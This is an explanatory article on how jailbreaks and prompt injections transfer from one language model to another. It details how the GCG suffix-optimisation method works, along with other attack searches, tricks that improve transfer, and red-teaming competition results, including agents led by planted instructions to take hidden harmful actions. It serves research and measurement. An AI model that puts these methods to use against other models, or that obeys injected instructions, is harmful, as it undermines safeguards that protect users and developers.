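# Transfer of adversarial prompts between language models, and the comparison with software monoculture

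## What does it mean for an attack to transfer between language models?

An adversarial prompt is an input built to make a language model do what its developer trained it not to do. People usually find such a prompt by working on one model, called the source model. They may then try it on a target model, which they didn't use in the search. If the same text also works there, as it sometimes does, the attack has transferred.

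A language model takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pre-training, developers fit the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including harmful text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers give it example conversations to imitate, then adjust it towards answers that raters prefer. This includes safety training, in which the examples include harmful requests and the preferred answer is a refusal. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, note that the effect of safety training seems to be quite shallow. An attacker who can write the opening words of the model's reply can often get the model to write the rest.

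A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that a user uses to get a model to produce content it is trained to refuse. The user may wrap the request in a role-play or translate it into a language that is rare in the training data. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim of someone else, who plants an instruction in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe an assistant that checks an inbox for urgent mail. An instruction in a spoofed marketing email gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so the user misses the deadline.

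An attacker can do more with an open-weight model than with a closed one. A closed model is reachable only through its developer's service, where the attacker can send text, read replies and try again. Anyone can download the parameters (the "weights") of an open-weight model, which also lets an attacker compute gradients to estimate which replacement for each token in the prompt would make a compliant answer more likely. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used gradients to compute adversarial suffixes, strings of often meaningless tokens appended to a request. An attacker with the weights can also read the model's internal activations, retrain it, or run a million attempts with nobody watching. None of this is possible on a closed model, so the attacker does it on a stand-in model and hopes the result transfers.

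### Adversarial images

The idea is older than chatbots. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest pixel changes that would make a classifier mislabel images it had labelled correctly. To test whether these changes would also fool a network trained on different data, they split 60,000 handwritten digits into halves and trained networks separately on each. They then took images distorted just enough to fool one network every time and gave them to a network of identical design trained on the other half. The second network misclassified only 5.9% of them, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When the researchers enlarged the distortions by about 40% on average, its error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of the larger size still produced only 2.7%. Transfer was partial, and it was weaker in the opposite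 direction, where the enlarged distortions made for the second network caused the first to misclassify 27% of images.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, turned this into an attack on a service whose internals they could not see. They sent a small set of images to a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind and trained a substitute network on the labels it returned. They then made new images by slightly altering the old ones in the directions that most changed the substitute's output, asked the service to label them, and retrained the substitute. After several rounds, they computed adversarial images on the substitute and submitted them to MetaMind's network, which misclassified 84.24% of them. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used 800 queries per service to reach misclassification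 rates of 96.19% against Amazon and 88.94% against Google. They also tabulated how well attacks transferred between different kinds of model. Decision trees misclassified between 47% and 89% of the images, depending on the kind of model that supplied the attack, and a deep neural network misclassified between 0.8% and 38%.

### What carries over

People use the word "transfer" for several different things when they discuss language models. In the strict sense, an attack transfers when the same text works on a different model. A universal attack is one that works for many different requests or tasks. Zou and colleagues optimised their suffixes over many harmful requests at once to make them universal in this sense, but a suffix can be universal on one model and fail on every other. When Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, deny that these suffixes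 are universal, they mean that the suffixes do not work reliably across models.

A strategy can also transfer when its exact wording does not. Suppose somebody finds a fictional frame that works on one model, tries it on another, gets a refusal, and then rewrites it successfully. The two models seem to share a weakness, but the attacker used the second model's replies to find wording that worked. This often happens when people attack many models at once. Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models, and they warn that participants could adapt a trick from one model to the next, which may inflate the apparent transfer. By contrast, *CounterSteer* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, replayed fixed texts that people had tuned against other models, so it could not measure what those people would have achieved by adapting to the new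 target.

Finally, the attacker may itself be a model. Some methods train one language model to write attacks on another. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), lists this among seven types of attack. Such an attacker writes new prompts for each new target, so its skill transfers and no single prompt has to work on both models. A filter that recognises a known prompt can block it on any model, but it is much less effective against a strategy, and even less effective against a model that generates new variants.

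### A transfer table

Researchers measure transfer in the strict sense by rerunning a chosen set of attacks unchanged on the target and judging the replies. Xu and colleagues define the transfer rate as η = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ, where N is the number of attacks and Sᵢ is 1 if attack i succeeds on the target and 0 if it fails. Dividing η by α, the attack success rate on the source, gives the transfer ratio γ = η/α.

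The measured transfer rate depends on which attacks are rerun. Rerunning only those that worked on the source model will usually give a higher rate than rerunning all of them, because it leaves out the attacks that failed there. Dziemian and colleagues selected attacks this way for their benchmark, taking up to nine successful ones for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. Angell and colleagues instead ran the same 10,329 prompts (33 jailbreak strategies applied to 313 requests) on each of 20 models and took ten replies to each prompt. They kept both the mean and the maximum score of the ten replies. A prompt that fully succeeds once and fails nine times has a mean of 0.1 and a maximum of 1, and a paper could report either.

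In this invented example, an attacker has 100 harmful requests and three target models, A, B and C. For each model, the attacker builds one adversarial prompt per request, then tries every prompt once on all three models. The last row gives the results of making the same requests without adversarial prompts.

| Attacks found on | Tried on A | Tried on B | Tried on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 45% |
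| B | 8% | 60% | 48% |
| C | 6% | 12% | 90% |
| No attack | 2% | 10% | 40% |

The diagonal shows how often attacks succeed on the model they were developed against, and the other cells in the first three rows show transfer. A's attacks have a higher raw success rate on C than on B (45% against 30%, or transfer ratios of 0.56 and 0.38). But C gives harmful answers to 40 of the 100 requests without any attack. A's attacks add only 5 percentage points on C and 20 on B, so they transfer better to B once this baseline is subtracted. Transfer between A and B is also asymmetric, since B's attacks add only 6 points on A.

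This is why the last row has to be subtracted. Meade and colleagues report this difference, with negative values set to zero, because a success rate alone does not show that the attack did anything. The differences are still hard to compare across targets, because C can gain at most 60 points while B can gain 90. If A's attacks never stop a target from answering a request it would otherwise have answered, they succeed on 5 of the 60 requests that C refuses without an attack (8%) and 20 of the 90 that B refuses (22%). It would be cleaner still to remove, before the experiment, any request that a target answers without an attack.

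A no-attack rate of 40% is plausible. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined an evaluation in which models complied with between 31% and 52% of 160 supposedly harmful requests without any attack. Many of the requests turned out to be harmless, such as one for tips on using dating apps. Published tables do not always make it easy to subtract the no-attack rate from the transfer rate. *JailBound* (2026) reports average transfer rates of 24.0% to 50.2% from one Qwen model to four Llama models, but lists the targets' initial success rates in a separate table.

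The baseline also needs as many tries as the attack gets. An attack that gets fifty tries on a target, compared with a plain request that gets one, will appear to transfer even if it does nothing. If a plain request succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the probability of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01 and K = 90, that is about 60%. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2, a small open-weight model from 2023. Their strictest judge counted no successes with one reply per request, but at least one success for half the requests with 100 replies each at an ordinary randomness setting. Chouldechova and colleagues got a success rate of 83% from the same model with 50 replies per request and high randomness. The best jailbreak in the evaluation they were re-examining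 had scored 88%, though with a slightly different judge.

Transfer also depends on the target's setup, since people attack a model together with the instructions around it. In the *CounterSteer* replay, the test scenario included two short warnings against following planted instructions. Removing both raised the transfer rate from 7.0% to 25.4% on the same model with the same attacks.

### Judging the replies

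A person or program has to decide which replies count as successes. Early studies often used a list of refusal phrases and counted any reply without one as a success. This method is easy to run and repeat, but it overstates success, sometimes greatly. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translates the replies back. Across three models, it succeeded 96.0% of the time by phrase matching, but only 2.7% of the time according to a judge that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. They also read the 50 final replies from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Nobody had validated the stricter judge for this setting, so 2.7% isn't the true rate either, but it must be far closer.

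Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had five people rate each of 1,361 replies and compared the ratings with those of automated judges. One of these judges, phrase matching, scored replies 0.48 too high on average on a scale from 0 to 1. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, with a rank correlation of −0.39 against the human ranking. Part of the reason is that jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make the model less capable, so the attacker gets a useless answer. The paper's own judge gives any refusal zero and otherwise averages ratings for specificity and convincingness.

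Newer judges do better, but unevenly. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six of them on replies that people had already labelled. In one of its two datasets, none of the 330 replies is an explicit refusal, so a perfect refusal detector would have counted them all as successful jailbreaks, but the human labels count only 73. The best judge wrongly counted 3.9% of the failures as successes. More than a third of the replies that the weakest judge counted as successes were failures. Prompt injections are easier to score, because a program can often check whether the model took the forbidden action. Dziemian and colleagues had such a check in 39 of their 41 scenarios.

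Transfer tables can also mislead because the judge's error rates may differ between targets. Let α now be the true success rate on a target. The judge will on average report a rate of TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes it recognises and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two targets, both with a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge reports 60% for one target and 46% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on their replies. In a table, this would look like a 14-point difference in transfer. They recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each target and publishing them with the results.

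## Do attacks computed on open models work on closed ones?

In 2023, attacks computed on open models often worked on closed ones. Zou and colleagues computed a few suffixes on small open-weight models, and at least one of these worked on GPT-3.5 for most of their harmful requests, and on GPT-4 for nearly half. Suffixes computed in much the same way now fail almost every time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Several studies document this decline, but its cause is less clear. Developers may have learned to train more robust models, or the models may resist only this particular attack, in which case somebody may find a better one.

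### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou and colleagues called their method Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It starts with a harmful request followed by a suffix of placeholder tokens, usually 20, and replaces these tokens one at a time to make the model begin its reply by agreeing and repeating the request, as in "Sure, here is how to ...". A model that begins this way will probably continue with the answer. The target phrase repeats the request because a suffix could also make a bare "Sure" more likely by changing the subject, for instance to a request for a joke.

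The loss is the negative log-probability of that opening. If q is the request, s the suffix and y₁ … y_H the tokens of the opening, then

L(s) = −log p(y₁ … y_H | q, s) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | q, s, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁).

The lower the loss, the more likely the model is to begin its reply by agreeing. The loss is only a proxy for what the attacker wants, because a model can agree at first and then refuse.

Vicuna, the main source model, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so there are about 640,000 ways to change one token of a 20-token suffix. Running the model on all of them at every step would take far too long. The gradient gives a faster estimate of how each swap would change the loss, but the estimate is often poor because it treats the choice of token as if it could vary smoothly. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist the 256 most promising replacements at each position. It picks 512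 swaps from the shortlist at random, runs the model on each, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss, and repeats this 500 times. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, worked similarly but chose a single position before each step. When the task was to make Vicuna output an exact harmful string, AutoPrompt succeeded for 25% of the strings and GCG for 88%.

A suffix fitted to one request on one model may work only because of quirks of that request and model. To find suffixes that worked more widely, Zou and colleagues summed the losses over 25 requests, adding each new request only after the suffix worked for the earlier ones. They also summed the losses over two or four models. They then kept a swap only if it helped across the whole set. Summing gradients across models requires a shared tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), because otherwise the same entry in two gradients would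 refer to different tokens. Zou and colleagues used two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco, all built on Meta's LLaMA, so their source models were closely related.

### The 2023 results

They then tried the suffixes on 388 new requests. The table gives the percentage that succeeded on each closed model.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
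| Request plus an instruction to begin with assent | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The last row has the highest figures, but it counts a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked: the three computed ones or a fourth made by joining them together. A single suffix worked much less often. The test also ran each prompt eight times on PaLM 2, because its answers varied between runs.

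Chance may explain much of the difference between rows, because there are so few suffixes. For example, the better of two suffixes computed without Guanaco succeeded 2.6% of the time on Claude 1 and 34.5% on GPT-4, while the single suffix computed with Guanaco among the source models succeeded 37.6% and 29.1% of the time.

Zou and colleagues hesitated to attribute the low attack success rate on Claude 2 to its training, because Claude's chat interface appeared to run a content filter before the model saw the text. In at least one case they got past the filter by first playing a word game with the model, in which other words stood in for the key terms of the request. They also suspected that GPT-3.5 was an unusually easy target, because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies.

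### The re-examination

Meade and colleagues reran the experiment on 13 open models, in a paper they later retitled *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. They computed three suffixes on each of the three groups of source models that Zou and colleagues had used. They judged the responses with Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, instead of a list of refusal phrases. They also chose more varied requests, since 25 of the original ones contained the word "bomb".

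The suffixes worked to some extent on MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B. On Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the mean gain over the plain request was zero. Developers had trained these three for safety using human or AI preferences between answers, but had trained MPT and Guanaco only to imitate example answers. The test favored the suffixes because the researchers scored them on the same 25 requests they had used to compute them.

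Next they computed suffixes on six preference-trained models, singly and in pairs, and none transferred consistently. Suffixes computed on the 7B version of Llama 2 failed on the 13B version, and vice versa, although the two models share a developer and a tokenizer. These failures don't show much about transfer, because the search had often failed on the source model already. Suffixes computed on Llama 2 13B raised its own rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points. Of three suffixes computed on both sizes together, two got no harmful answers from either.

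The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. For open target models, Zou and colleagues had reported the best of three suffixes, whereas Meade and colleagues averaged over three, and individual suffixes varied greatly. An attacker who can try several suffixes cares about the best one. The average is more useful for predicting whether a single run of GCG will produce a transferable suffix, and by that measure it usually did not.

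A 2024 variant called IRIS also optimised the suffix to suppress the source model's internal refusal signal, and it transferred more often to the closed models of the time.

### Transfer to recent closed models

Later studies tried the same attack on several closed models and found that it succeeded much less often on newer ones. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), GCG suffixes succeeded about 98% of the time on GPT-3.5, 13% on GPT-4o and about 1% on Claude Sonnet 4. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that transferred GCG suffixes succeeded 31% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 0% on GPT-5.

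The drop from 31% to 0% overstates how much the suffixes' effect fell. GPT-4.1 answered 16% of the same requests with no attack, and GPT-5 answered none, so the suffixes added about 15 points on GPT-4.1 and nothing on GPT-5. The success rates of PAIR and TAP, two methods in which a language model writes fluent jailbreaks, also fell, from 41% and 43% on GPT-4.1 to 0% on GPT-5.

The most careful recent test concerns prompt injection. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which a model reads emails, makes payments and books travel for a user. They planted an instruction in the material the model would read, and ran GCG on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to compute 15 tokens to put before the instruction and 15 to put after it. Some injections were specific to one task, and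 others were universal. A program checked whether the model carried out the forbidden action. They then tested the same injections on seven other models.

| Target | Task-specific | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

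These rates come from 20 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal, chosen because the injections had already worked on Qwen3-4B. That makes the failures on GPT-5 and Claude stronger evidence against transfer. The rates within the Qwen family need more caution, because some of the success on the larger Qwen models may not be due to GCG. On Qwen3-4B, the instruction without any computed tokens worked about 25% of the time in AgentDojo's Slack tasks and 20% in its banking tasks.

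Hofer and colleagues also attacked GPT-5 directly with TAP, which needs only the replies that any customer can see. One model writes candidate injections, another scores how the target reacts, and the search refines the most promising candidates. The best version succeeded in 4.7% of runs, and over four independent searches it succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairings. With a mean of 4.7%, four runs per pairing could succeed on at most 18.8% of them, so the 30% presumably also counts the six times that the researchers ran each injection. GCG injections transferred from the open models succeeded less than 1% of the time on the same benchmark. Against GPT-5, ordinary access to the target therefore helped an attacker more than full access to a small open model. However, TAP had a strong attacker model, because GPT-5 itself wrote the injections. When GPT-5 mini wrote them, the success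 rate of universal injections fell from 4.7% to 0.4%.

### Patches and filters

Patches against published strings are the weakest explanation for the decline, because they can't explain why new strings fail. Hofer and colleagues computed new strings, for a different purpose and on a model that did not exist in 2023. Developers can easily block a published string, though. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their results before publication and expected their examples to stop working. Meade and colleagues gave possible patches as one reason for not drawing conclusions from closed models.

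Filters are harder to rule out because a closed service may contain several programs besides the model, and a customer who gets a refusal often can't tell which one produced it. Adversarial suffixes are especially easy to filter because they look odd. Lian and colleagues tested a filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability, and it limited GCG's success rate to between 1% and 32% on four open models. It isn't public whether OpenAI or Anthropic uses such a filter.

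Lian and colleagues tested GPT-5 through Microsoft's Azure service, which adds its own filters. They write that GPT-5 had often begun a harmful answer when a filter cut it off. According to the error message they reproduce, however, the prompt triggered the filter. If so, GPT-5 may never have started to answer, and the test doesn't measure how it would have responded. Their 0% for GCG therefore applies to GPT-5 combined with Azure's filters, and GPT-5 alone could be more vulnerable.

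Filters for harmful content matter less for the injection results, because the injections ask for actions such as sending an email, which these filters have little reason to block. When Hofer and colleagues examined TAP's failures on GPT-5, they found that the model often ignored the injected instruction and continued with the user's task, or asked for more details. In those cases, the model itself stopped the attack. A separate detector could still have caught the GCG injections, but TAP's failures make it less likely that filters explain the whole gap.

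### Better training

Open models allow a cleaner test of the effect of training, because researchers can attack them directly, without a filter. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned one model to imitate the answers of Llama 2 7B Chat. Across five sets of harmful requests, it gave harmful answers only 0.2% of the time, about as rarely as the original. Yet GCG broke it within the first few steps, while the original was slow and difficult to attack. Their other imitation-trained models were similarly fragile. The way a developer trains a model to refuse clearly affects how well it withstands suffixes, and testing with plain requests won't reveal the difference.

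*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) collects results for GCG run directly on several open models. GCG succeeded on 90% of requests with Vicuna, 44% with Llama 2 and 9% with Llama 3. The paper also introduces another search method, RAILS, which reached 93% on the same Llama 3 model. Llama 3's training had made effective suffixes harder for GCG to find but had not eliminated them, so the fall in GCG's success rate does not show that training had nearly solved the problem by 2024.

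The same could be true of GPT-5. Only OpenAI can find out, because the test requires running a strong search on the model's weights. If that search mostly failed, training would be the likely explanation for the poor transfer. If it succeeded easily, the attacks transfer poorly because outsiders have been searching on the wrong models.

### Weak optimisers

GCG is an old method for this field, and the gradients it uses to shortlist tokens may contribute little. When Hofer and colleagues replaced the shortlist with random tokens, the success rate on Qwen3-4B was about 33%, compared with 25% for standard GCG. RAILS uses no gradients either. It changes tokens at random and scores the results by the probabilities the source model assigns, counting later tokens of the opening only once the model gets the earlier ones right. It also keeps varied candidates from the whole search, while GCG keeps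 only the suffix with the lowest loss.

RAILS transferred better than GCG to some closed models. Its success rate was 83% on GPT-3.5, compared with 54% for GCG, and 51% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 13%. On GPT-4 Turbo the rates were nearly the same, at 22% for RAILS and 20% for GCG. The attacker could try up to 20 candidates per request, so the comparison favours RAILS if the older GCG results were measured with fewer. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A suffix produced by running an improved optimiser on Vicuna-7B worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo 82% of the time, but success rates were low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models.

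Searching harder on the source model can even make transfer worse. Zou and colleagues saw success on closed models rise during the first half of a GCG run and then start to fall, while the loss on the source models was still falling slightly. Nurlanov and colleagues found that suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the source model, but those of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a related effect when suffixes are transferred from one request to another on a single model, Mistral-7B. Suffixes that GCG had optimised poorly (a loss of 1.5 or more) worked on other requests 71% of the time, compared with 46% for well-optimised ones. In each case the search seems to have begun fitting peculiarities of the source. An optimiser that reaches a lower loss, the usual standard, may therefore be a worse choice for producing attacks that transfer.

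A different objective may help more. *Learning to Inject* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train suffixes for prompt injection against GPT-5 nano. One recurring nonsense pattern from this training also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, for up to 70 pairings of user task and injected task. So at least one fairly recent closed model is still vulnerable to meaningless strings, though the source model here was also closed.

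### Surrogates that are too small or too different

Hofer and colleagues used a single small source model, and they note that several might have transferred better. Some evidence supports this. When Nurlanov and colleagues added Llama 3 to their source models, success on GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12% to 22%. RAILS can combine models with different tokenizers because it doesn't need to add up gradients. In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) trained a small network to generate new suffixes from 1,686 that GCG had computed on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The network's suffixes succeeded for 45% of requests on GPT-4o. AmpleGCG-Plus, an older generator, succeeded for 1% when trained only on suffixes computed on Llama 2, and for 22% when its training suffixes also came from Vicuna and Guanaco.

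In all three of those figures, a request counts as a success if any of 100 suffixes worked. On Llama 2 13B, Rajput and Subramanyam's generator succeeded for 96% of requests with 100 suffixes, 48% with 15 and 5% with one. Most suffixes worked poorly on their own, so the attack depended on trying many of them, which suits an attacker who can send 100 messages unnoticed. The 45% therefore isn't comparable with a success rate for single attempts.

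Size alone doesn't seem to be the main barrier. The injections worked about a quarter of the time on Qwen3-235B, which has nearly 60 times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, but failed on GPT-5 mini. Using a larger source model hasn't ensured transfer either, at least for other kinds of attack. *A2M* (2026) describes attacks on agents that use third-party tools, optimised on GLM-4.6, a large open-weight model. When used unchanged on GPT-5, they got the model to call the attacker's tool in 65% to 76% of runs, but achieved the attacker's aim in none of the runs in two scenarios and 22% in a third. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), the 40 most successful conversations found on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had an average success rate of no more than 16.2% when replayed word for word on two Claude models.

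Differences in training seem to matter more. *Snare* (2026) compared open models with copies fine-tuned using LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Even this light fine-tuning sharply reduced the transfer of suffixes between the two versions. Closed models differ far more than this from any open surrogate, unless an attacker trains the surrogate on the closed model's answers.

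A small, old surrogate can still produce text that works on GPT-5. Lian and colleagues' method searches for short, grammatical additions to a request and scores them by whether the source model gives a harmful answer in any wording. With Vicuna-7B as the source, its success rate on GPT-5 was 18.7%, through the same Azure filters that may have stopped the GCG suffixes. When the search extended the text by one token at a time instead of four, the rate was only 1.7%. This is a single result from the method's designers, and nobody seems to have repeated it. If it holds up, a surrogate's age and size matter less than what the attacker uses it to search for, and GCG's near-zero rates on GPT-5 are partly due to GCG itself.

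My best guess is that training and mismatched surrogates explain most of the decline, and that filters add an unknown amount on some services.

The results for the newest models in these studies don't settle whether attacks computed on open models work on them, because they were tested with a different kind of attack. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a language model to write prompt injections against GPT-5.6-Terra, then used it without further training on GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model of that family. It succeeded in 2.9% of single attempts, and within ten attempts in 7.3% of cases. These low rates don't show that Sol would resist an attacker trained against it. Before training, the attacker did about as poorly against Terra, at 1.9% and 6.1%, and training against Terra raised its success rate within ten attempts to 45%.

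## Do attacks written by people transfer more widely?

Attacks written by people often transfer more widely, but this depends heavily on which model the attack first worked on. In the largest recent test, attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model at least 44% of the time. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker open-weight model, worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time, which is no better than the suffixes that Hofer and colleagues computed on a small Qwen model. But people, unlike GCG, don't need a model's weights, so they can attack the most robust closed models directly.

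### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The test developed from a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian and colleagues count about 272,000 attempted attacks on 13 models and report that 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

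In each of the 41 scenarios, an AI agent was partway through a task. In 18 the agent used tools such as email or home controls, in 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a computer through its screen. Participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause. They wrote one piece of the material the agent was about to read, such as a product review or a code comment. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take the action without revealing the attack in its final reply. Real attackers seldom know this much about their target, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the participants' success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

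The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 1.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% on Kimi K2. In the two main rounds, participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13.

Part of this gap comes from the concealment rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. Its reply also met the other criteria in about 53% of those cases, compared with about 24% for Opus. Given its overall rate of 0.5%, Opus must have taken the action in roughly 2% of attempts. So Gemini took the action about eight times as often as Opus, and its replies were also more likely to conceal it. Together, these differences produce the 17-fold gap in the overall rates.

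### Rerunning the attacks on every model

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, unchanged, on all 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 53% succeeded on Qwen3 VL, 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rate was 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which nobody had attacked in the competition, and 2.5% on Opus 4.5.

These averages depend on where the attacks came from. The researchers took up to nine attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, which gave 344 from Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 44 from Opus, because few had worked on Opus. The averages also include each model's results on the attacks taken from it. For Opus, 2.5% is about 67 successes. At least half of its own 44 attacks worked again, so they account for at least 22 of those successes. Without its own attacks, the success rate on Opus is no more than about 1.7%.

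Splitting the results by source shows the asymmetry.

| Attacks found on | Number | Worked on Opus 4.5 | Worked on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (repeats) | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | at least 12% | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models |

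An attack that gets past Opus will probably get past a weaker model too, but attacks that get past Qwen3 VL almost never work on Opus. None of the 276 tested did, so the true rate is unlikely to be much above 1%. The top row is less certain because it is based on only 44 attacks, which come from fewer than half of the scenarios.

### Strength, or a deeper shared weakness?

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, and that many models share these weaknesses. On this explanation, attacks on vulnerable models rely on simpler tricks that robust models resist. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government centre that worked on the study, describes shared weaknesses only as a potential reason why some attacks worked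 so widely.

The asymmetry alone is weak evidence for a deeper flaw, because it has a much simpler possible explanation. Suppose every attack has a single strength and every model a single threshold, and an attack works whenever its strength reaches the threshold. People try the same 1,000 attacks on three invented models, Low, Middle and High. Eighty attacks are strong enough for Low, 20 of those are strong enough for Middle, and 4 of those 20 are strong enough for High. The success rates are 8%, 2% and 0.4%, a spread much like the Arena's. The successful attacks transfer as follows.

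| Attacks found on | Tried on Low | Tried on Middle | Tried on High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (80) | 100% | 25% | 5% |
| Middle (20) | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| High (4) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

High's attacks work everywhere and Low's hardly ever work on High, yet nothing in the example gives the models a specific flaw in common. They could resist attacks for entirely different reasons. If r_A and r_B are the success rates of the whole pool of attacks on models A and B, the share of A's successful attacks that also work on B is

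min(1, r_B / r_A).

A common scale of strength seems to be a shared weakness in itself, because if models had nothing in common, an attack that was strong against one would be no better than average against another. But this claim is much vaguer than the one about instruction following, and it gives no reason to think that a single repair would help every model.

The Arena results also provide a rough check of the formula. Participants succeeded 1.3% of the time on Haiku 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5, so about 38% of the attacks that worked on Haiku should also work on Opus. The actual figure was no higher than 10%. Even if half of the attacks that are strong enough fail on any given rerun, the prediction only falls to about 19%. So giving each attack a single strength doesn't seem to fully explain transfer, even between one developer's models. However, the formula assumes that people try the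 same attacks on every model, which they did not, and the cap of nine attacks per pairing gives extra weight to scenarios in which successes were rare.

An attack's strength may also depend partly on its scenario. Some harmful actions look almost like part of the agent's job, and perhaps any competent attack can trigger them on any model. If the few scenarios in which people broke Opus were mostly of this kind, the attacks that broke Opus would transfer widely even if they were no better written than the rest. The attacks that broke Qwen3 VL, by contrast, would include many from scenarios in which nobody broke Opus. Comparing attacks that broke different models within the same scenario would separate the effect of the scenario from that of the writing, provided there were enough successes on Opus.

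### One template in 21 scenarios

Attacks that succeed in many settings might be better evidence of a shared flaw. To find them, Dziemian and colleagues converted the successful attacks into vectors that represent their meaning, linked every pair with a cosine similarity above 0.8, and looked for linked groups covering at least three scenarios. The largest group has 63 nearly identical attacks. Together, they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 present the agent's task as a simulation and the injected text as the simulation's controls.

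A single participant wrote all 63 attacks. Each is in the group because it worked on some model in some scenario, so the group shows that one person succeeded against nine models by adjusting a template, but not that any one text worked on all nine. This is evidence that a strategy transfers, which is a weaker claim than transfer in the strict sense. Dziemian and colleagues also link sudden jumps in the number of successes on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 to the discovery of templates that worked broadly.

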